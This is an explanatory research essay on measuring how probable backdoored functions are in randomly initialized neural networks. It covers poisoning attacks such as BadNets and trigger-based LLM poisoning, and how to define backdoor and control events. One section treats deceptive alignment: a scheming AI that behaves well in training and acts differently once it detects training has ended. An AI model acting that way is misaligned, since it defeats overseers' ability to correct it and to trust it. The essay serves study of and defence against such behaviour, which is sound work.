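# Measuring the prior probability of backdoored functions in neural networks

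## What the prior probability of a backdoor means

A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers, determine which function. A backdoor is a hidden exception in that function. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but does something an attacker chose when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The classic image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a special sticker on it. A yellow Post-it note worked as the trigger, and accuracy on unmarked signs dropped by less than 1%. For language, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models on data that included some documents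 with ordinary text followed by a trigger string and then random tokens. The trained models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal prose otherwise. In another version, the trigger made the model switch from English to German.

The clean rule is the input-output rule that the network is meant to learn, and it does not depend on the trigger. A backdoored function matches the clean rule on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's output when the trigger is present. Attackers usually install one through poisoned examples, which are training examples that contain the trigger and are labeled with the attacker's output. They measure the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the network gives that output.

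The prior probability of a backdoor is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a backdoored function, with no training and no attacker. Many people expect this probability to be tiny, but that could mean one in a million or one in a number with a million digits. Knowing its size would help explain why 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, because it would show how much those documents had to raise the probability of a backdoor.

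### From random weights to random functions

The weight distribution is the distribution from which random weights are drawn, usually the one used to initialize training. Each weight often follows a bell curve centered at zero. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez et al., 2020) calls the mapping from weights to behavior the parameter-function map. It defines P(f) as the probability that weights drawn from the weight distribution compute the function f, which is the integral of the weight density over all settings that compute f. P(f) is the prior mass of f, and the prior mass of a set of functions is the sum of its members' prior masses.

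A network with two weights is small enough to work out by hand. The input x is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 if not. The output is 1 when wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, where w and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centered on zero. This network can compute only four functions, including a clean rule, "always 0", and a backdoored function, "0 without the trigger, 1 with it". The backdoored function requires b to be negative and w to be larger than −b. The pairs (w, b) that meet these conditions form a 45-degree wedge of the plane, so the function's prior probability is 1/8. The clean rule occupies a 135-degree wedge, so its prior probability is 3/8. Counting functions without considering the weights would give each of the four a probability of 1/4.

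The wedges exist because many weight settings compute the same function. For example, doubling both w and b changes nothing. Larger networks have many more such redundancies. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function the same, and some weights have no effect on the data in question, such as those attached to a pixel that is blank in every image. The amount of redundancy a function has determines its prior mass.

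### Bits, nats and orders of magnitude

Prior probabilities are often too small to write conveniently as decimals, so people report their logarithms. A probability p corresponds to −log₂ p bits, −ln p nats, or −log₁₀ p orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is 3.32 bits or 2.30 nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured how far a network's weights can move from their trained values before its behavior changes. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated that random weights have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the surrounding region where behavior stays the same. This is equivalent to about 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million parameters.

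| Prior mass | Orders of magnitude | Bits | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 (the two-weight backdoor) | 0.90 | 3 | 2.08 |
| One in a million | 6 | 19.9 | 13.8 |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 38.5 | 128 | 88.7 |
| Pythia 31M, as Scherlis and Belrose estimate it | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 8.3 × 10⁸ |

Scherlis and Belrose also used nats to set the boundary of their region, which they drew at 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how far two models' predictions differ. This threshold sets how similar the behavior has to be, rather than how rare it is, which is what the 830 million nats in the table describe.

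For backdoors, the useful quantity is the log₂ ratio of the clean rule's prior mass to the backdoored function's, measured in bits. In the two-weight network, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. This log ratio is hard to measure when it is modest but both masses are extremely small. For example, a log ratio of 100 bits would mean odds of 10³⁰ to one against the backdoor, but it is only one part in twelve million of Pythia's 1.2 billion bits.

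### Why the prior could matter after training

Mingard and colleagues use Bayes' rule to bring in training data. Draw weights at random, throw away every draw that gets a training example wrong, and look at which functions remain. For a backdoored function B, a clean rule C and training data S, the rule in odds form is:

P(B | S) / P(C | S) = P(B) / P(C) × P(S | B) / P(S | C)

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If no training input contains the trigger, B and C fit the data equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. More data without the trigger will not change them. In the two-weight network, the odds stay at one to three however many times the training set includes the example x = 0 with target output 0.

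A single poisoned example (x = 1 should give 1) rules out the clean rule entirely if functions must fit the data exactly, but most loss functions used in practice penalize errors by degree. Scherlis and Belrose write the posterior as proportional to the prior times exp(−L), where L is the loss in nats. A backdoored function whose total loss on the poisoned examples is 30 nats lower than the clean rule's can therefore make up for a log prior that is 30 nats (about 43 bits) lower. However, a function that memorizes the poisoned examples and ignores the trigger everywhere else reduces the loss just as much, so the attack success rate may still be low even when the backdoored function is more probable than the clean rule.

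All of this describes random draws, but people train large networks with gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss. Prior mass would be relevant to training if the volume hypothesis were true. This is the claim that training finds solutions roughly in proportion to the share of weight space they occupy. In its strongest form, gradient descent samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the odds rule predicts outcomes directly. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They favor a looser version in which the chance of landing in a given low-loss region matches that region's prior mass, regardless of how solutions are distributed within the region.

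The evidence is mixed. Mingard and colleagues trained between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment and found that gradient descent reached each function about as often as the Bayesian posterior predicts, across several architectures and datasets. But *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that for matrix factorization, a standard theoretical model of deep networks, the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that gradient training generalizes better than random sampling, by a margin that generally shrinks as the training set grows. Prior mass therefore looks like a first approximation to what training does, and its accuracy may well depend on the network's shape and the amount of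 data.

### Extra machinery and the number of triggers

The argument for a low prior is that a backdoored network has to detect the trigger as well as classify the input. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with two networks side by side, one for each task, and a final layer that lets the detector overrule the classifier. An attacker who cannot change the architecture has to fit the detector into the existing weights. Each extra computation constrains some of those weights, which leaves fewer settings that work. Suppose a detector needs twenty weights to stay within ranges that each hold an eighth of that weight's prior probability. Those constraints alone would lower the log prior by 60 bits. The total reduction is smaller if the detector could sit in many different places, or if the clean rule already computes something similar.

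Belrose and Pope (2024) give another reason for the same conclusion in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a network with a backdoor triggered by a small patch must give different answers for two nearly identical images.

Belrose and Pope were writing about scheming, or deceptive alignment, rather than pixel patches. A scheming AI system behaves well in training to serve an ulterior aim, then acts differently once it detects that training is over. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group, regards this as a special kind of backdoor. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the well-behaved model corresponds to the unmodified one, and clues that training has ended correspond to the trigger. Hubinger (2022) points out in *How likely is deceptive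 alignment?* that a deceptive model and an aligned one are indistinguishable by their behavior in training, so which one training produces depends on the biases of the training process. In the odds rule, this is the case where the likelihood ratio is 1, which is why the analogy is attractive. Backdoors are also convenient to study because a researcher can plant one and test it with a known trigger.

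ARC acknowledges that the analogy has limits. A scheming model would have to arise from ordinary training, without an attacker, and its trigger would depend on its own reasoning about its situation. Scheming might also require no extra machinery, since a capable model may need general-purpose planning to do its task at all. ARC notes a worry that many forms of regularization (pressure toward simpler or smoother solutions) could favor deceptive strategies for that reason. A measurement of how much a sticker detector lowers a function's prior probability would therefore not transfer directly to scheming.

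The opposing intuition comes from counting. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* includes the argument that a very wide range of hidden goals would lead a model to behave well in training, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals. In some sense, then, there are "more" schemers. The same argument applies to backdoors, because there is only one clean rule but a vast number of possible triggers and attacker's outputs.

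Belrose and Pope respond by applying the same counting argument to a case where it fails. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of input-output rules that fit all the examples has about 430 million digits, and virtually all of these rules get new sums wrong. Trained networks do generalize, although counting the rules would predict severe overfitting. They argue that the counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility and gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides the possibilities up.

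Carlsmith replied in the comments that counting is still reasonable when one knows nothing else. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, and Bob ate out on Saturday, a Chinese restaurant is a decent guess. Evidence about Bob's tastes would override that guess, just as evidence about the biases of gradient descent would override an estimate based on counting.

Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. His version gives each program a weight that halves with each additional bit needed to specify it. Suppose the simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits, and a particular deceptive objective takes *l* bits to make it a long-term goal plus *b* bits to say which goal. Any long-term goal will do for deception, so the deceptive objectives together have the same weight as a single program of *l* bits. If *l* is smaller than *a*, they outweigh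 the simplest aligned objective, even though each of them may be more complex than it is. Belrose and Pope did not accept that this weighting describes neural networks.

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Hubinger agreed that counting functions directly does not work and accepted counting over a network's parameters instead, but thought nobody understands parameter space well enough to do it. One of the essay's authors wrote that the correct measure is the distribution that initializes the parameters, which is prior mass, but declined to call this a counting argument.

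For backdoors, the disagreement then depends on how many backdoored functions there are and how much less probable each is than the clean rule. If each of N backdoored functions is k bits less probable than the clean rule (a factor of 2^k), the whole set is k − log₂ N bits less probable. For handwritten digits on a 28-by-28 grid, if the trigger can be any black-and-white 3-by-3 pattern in any position and there are ten possible outputs, there are about 3.5 million combinations, so log₂ N is about 21.7. The clean rule is then about 300 times as probable as the whole set if k is 30, but the set is about 100 times as probable as the clean rule if k is 15. In practice k would vary from trigger to trigger, and the few most probable backdoored functions could account for most of the set's probability.

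Whether the number of possible backdoors outweighs the penalty for their complexity probably depends on the network. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 million random networks, each computing one of the 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. With each added bit of complexity, the number of functions roughly doubles, while in networks with small initial weights the prior probability of each function roughly halves. The two trends nearly cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as another. When the initial weights are drawn from a bell curve eight times as wide, prior probability falls more slowly with complexity, and complex functions dominate. None of these functions was a backdoor. If backdoored functions followed the first pattern, the number of possible triggers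 would cancel the penalty for specifying a particular one, leaving only the overhead of having a detector at all, which is the same kind of quantity as Hubinger's l.

### Rare weights and rare inputs

Prior mass is a probability over weights. It is easy to confuse with the probabilities in the backdoor literature, most of which are over inputs. The attack success rate, for example, is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works. In ARC's theory, the tolerance ε limits how often the original and backdoored functions may disagree on random inputs. ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can reliably recognize a triggered input in its formal game if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures flexibility, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters.

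We can't infer a function's prior mass from a small ε alone. A network that answers "3" to every handwritten digit disagrees with the clean rule about 90% of the time, yet random weights should produce it far more often than they produce an accurate digit reader. A function that departs from the clean rule on only one image in a billion could still be vastly less likely than the clean rule under random weights.

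### The missing measurement

No published work appears to report the prior mass of a backdoored function, even for a small network. Recent theory has focused instead on the resources an attacker needs. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives exact formulas for a single quadratic neuron that relate an attack's success to the fraction of poisoned data and the strength of the trigger.

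Scherlis and Belrose have the closest tool, but they only hope that their estimators can eventually detect backdoors. The misbehaving networks in their experiments were trained with an objective that rewarded errors on held-out data, and they had no trigger. A follow-up post, EleutherAI's *tyche poser comparison*, describes testing the method as a detector of misaligned models, on the theory that small changes to the weights might disturb a strategizing model's behavior more than an ordinary model's. Such a detector would only have to tell two trained networks apart, so it could work without anyone learning how many bits the backdoor adds.

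## Deciding which functions count as backdoored

Measuring the prior probability of backdoors requires a yes-or-no test to apply to each randomly drawn network. Small changes to the test can change the estimate by many bits, so a researcher should settle its details before drawing any networks.

The simplest formal definition comes from ARC's theory. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, start with an original function f, a distribution over inputs, and one particular input x*, the trigger. A function f* is a valid backdoored version of f if

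P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

The original function f and the backdoored function f* agree on almost all inputs and disagree on the trigger. In their formal game, the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker chooses f and before the attacker chooses f*. They explain this order with a class of functions that each output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an original that outputs 1 on the trigger and a "backdoored" version that outputs 1 on another random input, removing an exception at the trigger instead of adding one. A defender could not tell the two functions apart, because either way the defender would see a function with one exception at a random place and an unrelated random input.

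Christiano and colleagues also remark that when ε is small enough, the backdoored function must be "strange" compared with others in its class. This fits the intuition that backdoors have low prior mass, but their proof is about a class of functions and does not involve probabilities over weights.

Two changes adapt the definition to image classifiers. The attacker can put a patch on any image, so the test has to cover many triggered images instead of one. The attacker also wants the classifier to output a particular target class, so a change to any other class is not enough.

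### One trigger, a family, or any trigger at all

The narrowest event fixes the patch, its position and the target class in advance, which matches common practice. For example, the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) include a random 3-by-3 patch at a random position that stays the same for every triggered image in an attack. Under a wider event, a network is backdoored if any trigger from a stated family works.

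The 3-by-3 black-or-white patches from the previous section come in 2⁹ = 512 patterns and 26 × 26 = 676 positions on a 28-by-28 grid, which makes 346,112 triggers. If the target class is fixed and p is the average prior probability of the single-trigger events, the probability that at least one trigger works is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, 346,112 × p. In log₂ terms, this is at most log₂ 346,112 ≈ 18.4 bits above the average single-trigger probability. Letting the target vary as well raises the limit to the 21.7 bits computed earlier.

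The gain reaches 18.4 bits only if no network responds to more than one trigger. The exact relation is

P(at least one trigger works) = 346,112 × p / M,

where M is the average number of working triggers among networks that have at least one. Suppose every backdoored network detected one pattern wherever it appeared, as a convolutional network might. Each would respond to 676 triggers, and the gain would be only 9 bits.

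Studies of deliberately backdoored networks suggest that M is well above 1. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) concludes that a model generalizes from the attacker's trigger to a distribution of working triggers. In *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020), researchers ran 50 searches for effective 2-by-2 color patches on each of ten backdoored models and usually found four to six separate clusters of patches per model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines an alternative trigger as any transformation that moves the model's internal features into the same region as the original trigger does, and by that definition one backdoor has many triggers. A network can also hold several backdoors. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that if a class of functions has enough spare capacity to memorize patched inputs,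 an attacker can carry out k attacks with k different patches at once.

If any change to an image could be a trigger, every accurate network would count as backdoored, because an attacker could replace the whole image with a picture of the target digit. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rules this out by requiring that the trigger leave a person's classification of the image unchanged. Human perception can't be computed, so in practice the paper limits the size of the change, for example by capping the number of altered pixels.

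Even with such limits, they found backdoors that nobody had planted. They searched 56 normally trained models for triggers no larger than those in published attacks and found at least one in every model. On 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best small patches they found worked on 76% to 96% of test images. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made one ImageNet model assign 94% of the validation set to the target class. In a sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the prediction for 90% of the test samples.

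Tao and colleagues chose each trigger by optimization after training, an order that Christiano and colleagues forbid. If random networks that classify well can be fooled in the same way, the prior probability that a network is accurate and has some small trigger could be nearly as large as the prior probability that it is accurate. The measurement would then mostly reflect how easy it is to fool accurate networks. Fixing the trigger before drawing the weights avoids this. A researcher can still study a family of triggers by drawing several at random in advance and averaging the results.

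### Thresholds and false positives

A network rarely behaves perfectly, so the test needs a minimum clean accuracy and a minimum attack success rate. The usual formula for the attack success rate, as in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026), counts only images whose true class is not the target. Without that restriction, a perfect classifier unaffected by the trigger would have a 10% attack success rate on ten balanced classes, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class.

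Attack success alone is a poor test for backdoors in random networks. A network that outputs the target class for every input has an attack success rate of 100% but no backdoor, and such networks are common. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) passed CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs through untrained two-layer convolutional networks. Networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and max pooling most often put all or none of the images in the dog class, while those with tanh activations and average pooling most often split them evenly.

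Requiring a minimum clean accuracy removes these false positives. Francazi and colleagues show that on a balanced dataset with K classes, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − (G − 1/K), where G is the share of images assigned to the most popular class. Requiring 90% accuracy on ten classes therefore prevents any class from receiving more than 20% of the images. *DHBE* (2023) uses a stricter attack success rate that counts only non-target images the network classifies correctly without the trigger. A network that always outputs the target class has no such images, so its rate is zero divided by zero, and the test should record a failure. The accuracy threshold is still needed with this stricter rate, because a network that almost always outputs the target class might classify three non-target images correctly, assign all three to the target class when the patch appears, and score 100%.

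Another kind of false positive is a network that reacts to any disturbance. If a few white pixels anywhere in an image make the network output the target class, then the chosen patch works, but so do thousands of others. Whether this network counts as backdoored depends on the definition. A researcher who wants to count only networks that detect the chosen patch specifically can also require that most other patches do not change the output. This extra condition can lower the prior mass but cannot raise it.

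The attack success threshold has no natural value. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers under eight standard poisoning setups. Clean accuracy was about 87% in all of them, but accuracy on triggered images ranged from 11% to 76%. At the top of that range, the trigger rarely changed the outcome, so a threshold of 90% would exclude attacks that the literature calls backdoors. Reporting the prior mass as a curve over several thresholds makes more sense than picking one.

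In practice, the test can only check a finite list of images. Mingard and colleagues define a function by the labels it gives to a finite set of training and test inputs, and the same definition works here if the list includes triggered copies of images. Each event then becomes a set of n label constraints on ordinary images and m on triggered ones.

### Fitting the clean data first

Let C be the event that a network meets the clean accuracy threshold, and B the event that it also meets the attack success threshold. Then

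P(B) = P(C) × P(B | C).

The unconditional prior mass P(B) also reflects how improbable it is that a network reads digits correctly, which has nothing to do with the trigger and could account for many more bits than the trigger does. Suppose clean accuracy accounts for 200 bits and the trigger for another 30. If a change of architecture made digits 20 bits easier to read, the total would fall from 230 to 210, although the trigger was as improbable as before. The conditional probability P(B | C) would still correspond to 30 bits.

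The backdoor cost in bits compares the backdoor with the clean rule instead of with all networks that fit. Let K be the event that a network meets the clean threshold and also labels triggered images correctly. The backdoor cost is log₂ of P(K | C) / P(B | C). P(C) cancels out of this ratio, so unconditional probabilities give the same value. In the two-weight network from the previous section, the backdoored function has an unconditional probability of 1/8, or 3 bits. Half of all weight settings give the correct output when there is no trigger, so its conditional probability is 1/4, or 2 bits. The clean rule's conditional probability is 3/4, so the backdoor cost is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

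Conditioning works well only if C is strict enough. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random networks until they had 2,000 that correctly labeled 16 images of zeros and sevens. These networks averaged about 83% accuracy on new images. Many of them were making ordinary mistakes, so some triggered images would go to the target class for reasons unrelated to the patch. A result for P(B | C) should include the number of clean images used and the accuracy on images outside that set.

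### Backdoors and strong natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can distinguish backdoors from ordinary features of the data without further assumptions. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet. The pictures remained plausible and correctly labeled, but adding a hat to pictures of other animals made the trained model more likely to classify them as cats. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in the unmodified dataset, because adding one to a picture can make a classifier output "tennis ball". Earlier work they cite found that deer antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

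They formally define a feature as any function that outputs 1 for some images and 0 for others, so "contains the attacker's patch" is a feature in the same sense as "contains cat ears". To make detection possible, they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, where strength means how much the model's output on images with the feature changes when one more such image is added to the training data. They tested this by training 100,000 models for each setup on random subsets of the data, and the assumption appeared to hold in seven of the eight setups. In the eighth, the subsets still contained so many poisoned images that adding more changed nothing, and using smaller subsets fixed this.

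This assumption doesn't help define the prior event, because a randomly drawn network has no training set, so its features have no strength. The researcher has to supply the distinction by stating what the clean rule outputs on triggered images. If the clean rule labels a dog in a hat as a dog, then "cat" is the backdoored output. If the task is to name any object in the picture, "tennis ball" is a correct answer when the picture contains one, and there is no backdoor. Researchers who choose different clean rules can get different prior masses from the same random networks.

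Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion through statistics in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their detector must decide whether a model's training data came from a clean distribution or from a mixture of clean and backdoored data. The problem makes no sense if the two distributions can coincide, so they require a minimum distance between them. Even then, if the set of possible data points is infinite, every detector that lacks information about the attack has some attack it can't detect better than chance. They also observe that almost all published evaluations of defenses omit the false positive rate on clean models. A prior-mass study could make the same mistake by reporting only how often random networks pass the backdoor test, and not how often they pass comparable tests that involve no backdoor.

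### Control events

If a researcher finds that P(B | C) is 2⁻⁴⁰ for 20 triggered images, the number means little by itself, because any 20 extra label constraints are improbable. Peleg and Hein use the baseline that a completely random yes-or-no function fits n labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With ten classes, the same reasoning gives 10⁻²⁰ for 20 labels, or about 2⁻⁶⁶. A result of 2⁻⁴⁰ would then mean that the backdoor is far more probable than it would be under uniform guessing, but the clean labels might be even more probable.

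Control events put the backdoor on a scale. Each one keeps the n clean constraints and adds m others:

| Event | The m extra images | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Images with the patch | Target class |
| Trigger with no effect | The same images with the patch | Each image's correct class |
| Random relabeling | The same images with the patch | Labels drawn at random once |
| Exceptions without a trigger | Other ordinary images, no patch | Target class |
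| Natural feature | Images with, say, unusually thick strokes | Target class |

The gap between the first two rows is the number of extra bits the backdoor requires, as measured on those m images. Random relabeling measures how many bits m arbitrary labels require. The backdoor is likely to be more probable than this control, because it requires the same output on all m images and random networks favor nearly constant outputs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports this bias. Exceptions without a trigger are a fairer control. They also require a constant output, but the images have no patch in common, so the network has to memorize them. If the backdoor is much more probable than this second control, the networks are probably using the patch.

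The natural-feature control applies the point from Khaddaj and colleagues. If "thick strokes mean 7" and "a patch in the corner means 7" take about the same number of bits, the backdoor is about as probable under the prior as the natural feature. The natural feature should be about as rare as the patch and change a similar number of pixels, so that these differences don't confound the comparison. The clean set needs to exclude images with the feature, because otherwise the two sets of constraints contradict each other.

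Testing for an impossible backdoor can help check the code. On digits with a black background, an all-black patch in the corner leaves the image unchanged. No network can label an image correctly and also assign an identical copy to another class, so if the code counts any network as backdoored with this patch, it has a bug.

Researchers can adapt another control from experiments on trained models. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports a baseline attack success rate, the share of triggered images that a clean model assigns to the target class. The equivalent here is that share averaged over random networks that satisfy C. If the average were 10% and the images behaved independently, all 20 triggered images would reach the target with probability 10⁻²⁰. A much higher observed probability means the images tend to switch together, as they would if a single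 detector controlled them.

### The choice of weight distribution

A function's prior probability depends on the distribution of the weights, and some distributions don't favor the clean rule over backdoored ones. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, analyzed very wide random networks. With ReLU activations, the random functions tend to be simple. With the S-shaped erf activation, many layers and large weights, the outputs approach white noise, so a network's output on one input carries no information about its output on another. In that limit, every labeling of a list of distinct images is equally probable, so the difference between a backdoored labeling and the clean one is zero bits.

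Mingard and colleagues found that widening the bell curve for the weights weakened the preference for simple functions in tanh networks but had little effect in ReLU networks. Francazi and colleagues show that the way a researcher standardizes the input data can create or amplify a preference for one class, and that extra depth amplifies an existing preference. Researchers therefore have to specify the architecture and the data preparation along with the distribution of the weights.

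For one common type of network, the scale of the weights makes no difference at all. Peleg and Hein consider ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Multiplying a positive number γ into a ReLU's input multiplies its output by γ. If every weight in one layer is γ times larger, every class score at the end is therefore γ times larger as well:

f(W₁, …, γWₗ, …, W_L, x) = γ f(W₁, …, Wₗ, …, W_L, x).

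The highest score stays the highest, so the network assigns every image to the same class as before. Drawing a layer's weights uniformly from −1 to 1 or from −0.2 to 0.2 therefore gives the same prior over classifications, and so the same prior mass for any backdoor event that depends only on predicted classes.

Bias terms break this symmetry. In the two-weight network, w multiplies the trigger and b is a bias. If w's standard deviation is ten times b's, the backdoor cost falls from 1.6 bits to 0.2. If it is a tenth of b's, the cost rises to 4.9 bits, because w is then rarely large enough to outweigh a negative b. Tests based on loss or confidence depend on scale even without biases, because larger scores make the same predictions more confident.

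Gradient descent also depends on the scale of the weights. Peleg and Hein trained networks from several starting distributions and found that test accuracy varied considerably between them, although random sampling gave similar results for all of them. A researcher who plans to compare the prior with training should draw weights from the distribution used to initialize training, even when a rescaled version would give the same prior.

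## Counting randomly initialized networks

A single artificial neuron is small enough for an exact calculation of a backdoor's prior mass. Take a neuron with two inputs, each +1 or −1, that outputs the sign of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

where w₁, w₂ and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Let x₁ be the ordinary input and x₂ the trigger, with +1 meaning that the trigger is present. The clean rule is "output x₁". The backdoored rule outputs +1 whenever the trigger is present, and x₁ otherwise.

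The neuron computes the clean rule when w₁ is larger than |w₂| + |b|, because the other two terms are then too small to change the sign. Swapping the three parameters or reversing their signs leaves their joint distribution the same, so five other functions are equally probable: "output x₂", "always +1", and the opposites of all three. In the remaining cases, no parameter's absolute value exceeds the sum of the other two, and the function depends only on which of eight equally probable sign patterns the parameters have. Three positive signs give the backdoored rule, since the sum is then negative only when both inputs are −1. If each of the first six functions has probability q and each of the other eight has probability r, then 6q + 8r = 1.

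A second equation comes from the two inputs without the trigger. The neuron labels both correctly when w₁ > |b − w₂|, which has probability arctan(1/√2)/π ≈ 0.196. Three functions label both correctly: the clean rule, the backdoored rule, and a mirror-image backdoor whose trigger forces the output to −1. So q + 2r ≈ 0.196, and solving the two equations gives q ≈ 0.108 and r ≈ 0.044.

The backdoor therefore adds log₂(0.108/0.044) ≈ 1.3 bits. Among neurons that fit the clean inputs, about 22% have this backdoor, and about 45% have either this one or its mirror image. No neuron of this kind can output x₁ without the trigger and the opposite of x₁ with it, so that backdoor has a prior mass of zero.

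Exact answers also exist for neurons with more inputs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that, for a random neuron with n inputs of 0 or 1 and no bias term, the number of input patterns classified as 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The two smallest cases can be checked by hand. "Always 0" requires all n weights to be negative, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. To output 1 only when input i is on and every other input is off, the neuron needs wᵢ to be positive, all other weights to be negative, and wᵢ to have the smallest absolute value, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ/n. If "always 0" is the clean rule, adding an exception at one chosen pattern of this kind makes the function n times less probable, a difference of log₂ n bits, or 2.8 bits for seven inputs. The n possible exceptions together are exactly as probable as the clean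 rule, so here the number of possible triggers does offset the lower probability of each one.

### Tallying functions

For networks with hidden layers, researchers usually have to estimate prior mass by counting randomly drawn networks. They fix a finite list of inputs, draw weights many times, and record each network's outputs on the list. Those outputs define a function, and the function's share of the draws estimates its prior mass. If the definition of a backdoor uses accuracy thresholds, they instead count the networks that meet the thresholds. For the two-input neuron, a million draws would include about 43,900 backdoored neurons, enough to measure the 1.3-bit difference to within about 0.01 bits.

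*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) applied this procedure to a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible functions. The researchers drew up to ten billion networks and ranked the functions by how often each one appeared. The function ranked r-th had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r). This curve fit the data without adjustable parameters, since 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of possible functions. Switching between normal and uniform weight distributions, or changing their variance, made very little difference.

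If the curve holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws cover only about the first eight, and the rest is extrapolation. The curve also implies that nearly four-fifths of random networks compute functions that each have a probability below one in ten billion.

Mingard and colleagues extended the experiment in their Occam's razor paper, whose final version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Their main network had ten layers of 40 tanh units, and they again found that the probabilities of functions span about 38 orders of magnitude. ReLU networks behaved almost identically to tanh networks with small initial weights. Even in tanh networks whose initial weights were drawn from the widest bell curve, where complex functions dominate overall, they estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.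 The average probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, so the simplest functions would each have a probability of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Their 100 million draws would almost never produce a function that rare, so this figure must be an extrapolation too.

This setup can also measure backdoors, though neither paper is about them. Any of the seven inputs can serve as the trigger. For example, if the clean rule g ignores the seventh input, the backdoored rule can output 1 whenever that input is 1 and follow g otherwise. Both rules are among the 2¹²⁸ functions, so the log ratio of their counts estimates how much less likely the backdoored rule is than the clean one, provided both turn up often enough. This would be harder with very deep ReLU networks. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* shows that as layers are added, "always 0" and "always 1" each approach a probability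 of one half, which leaves few draws for any other function.

### An upper bound from description length

In these tallies, every high-probability function was simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this because of a general result in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The result applies to many systems that turn random inputs into outputs, from RNA folding to a model of financial trading. For a neural network, the random inputs are the weights and the output is the function the network computes.

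The result relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. One way to describe a function is to write a program that runs through all weight settings, lists every function with its probability, and then picks out the intended one. An efficient code needs only about −log₂ P(f) bits to pick out a function with probability P(f), so a probable function always has a short description. It follows that a function with no short description must be improbable. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so in practice researchers replace it with an approximation K̃, such as the size of a compressed file, and the bound becomes

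P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) − b).

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. Dingle and colleagues estimate a by dividing log₂ of the number of possible functions by the largest value of K̃, which usually gives a value between 0.1 and 10. They suggest setting b to zero or fitting it to a small sample.

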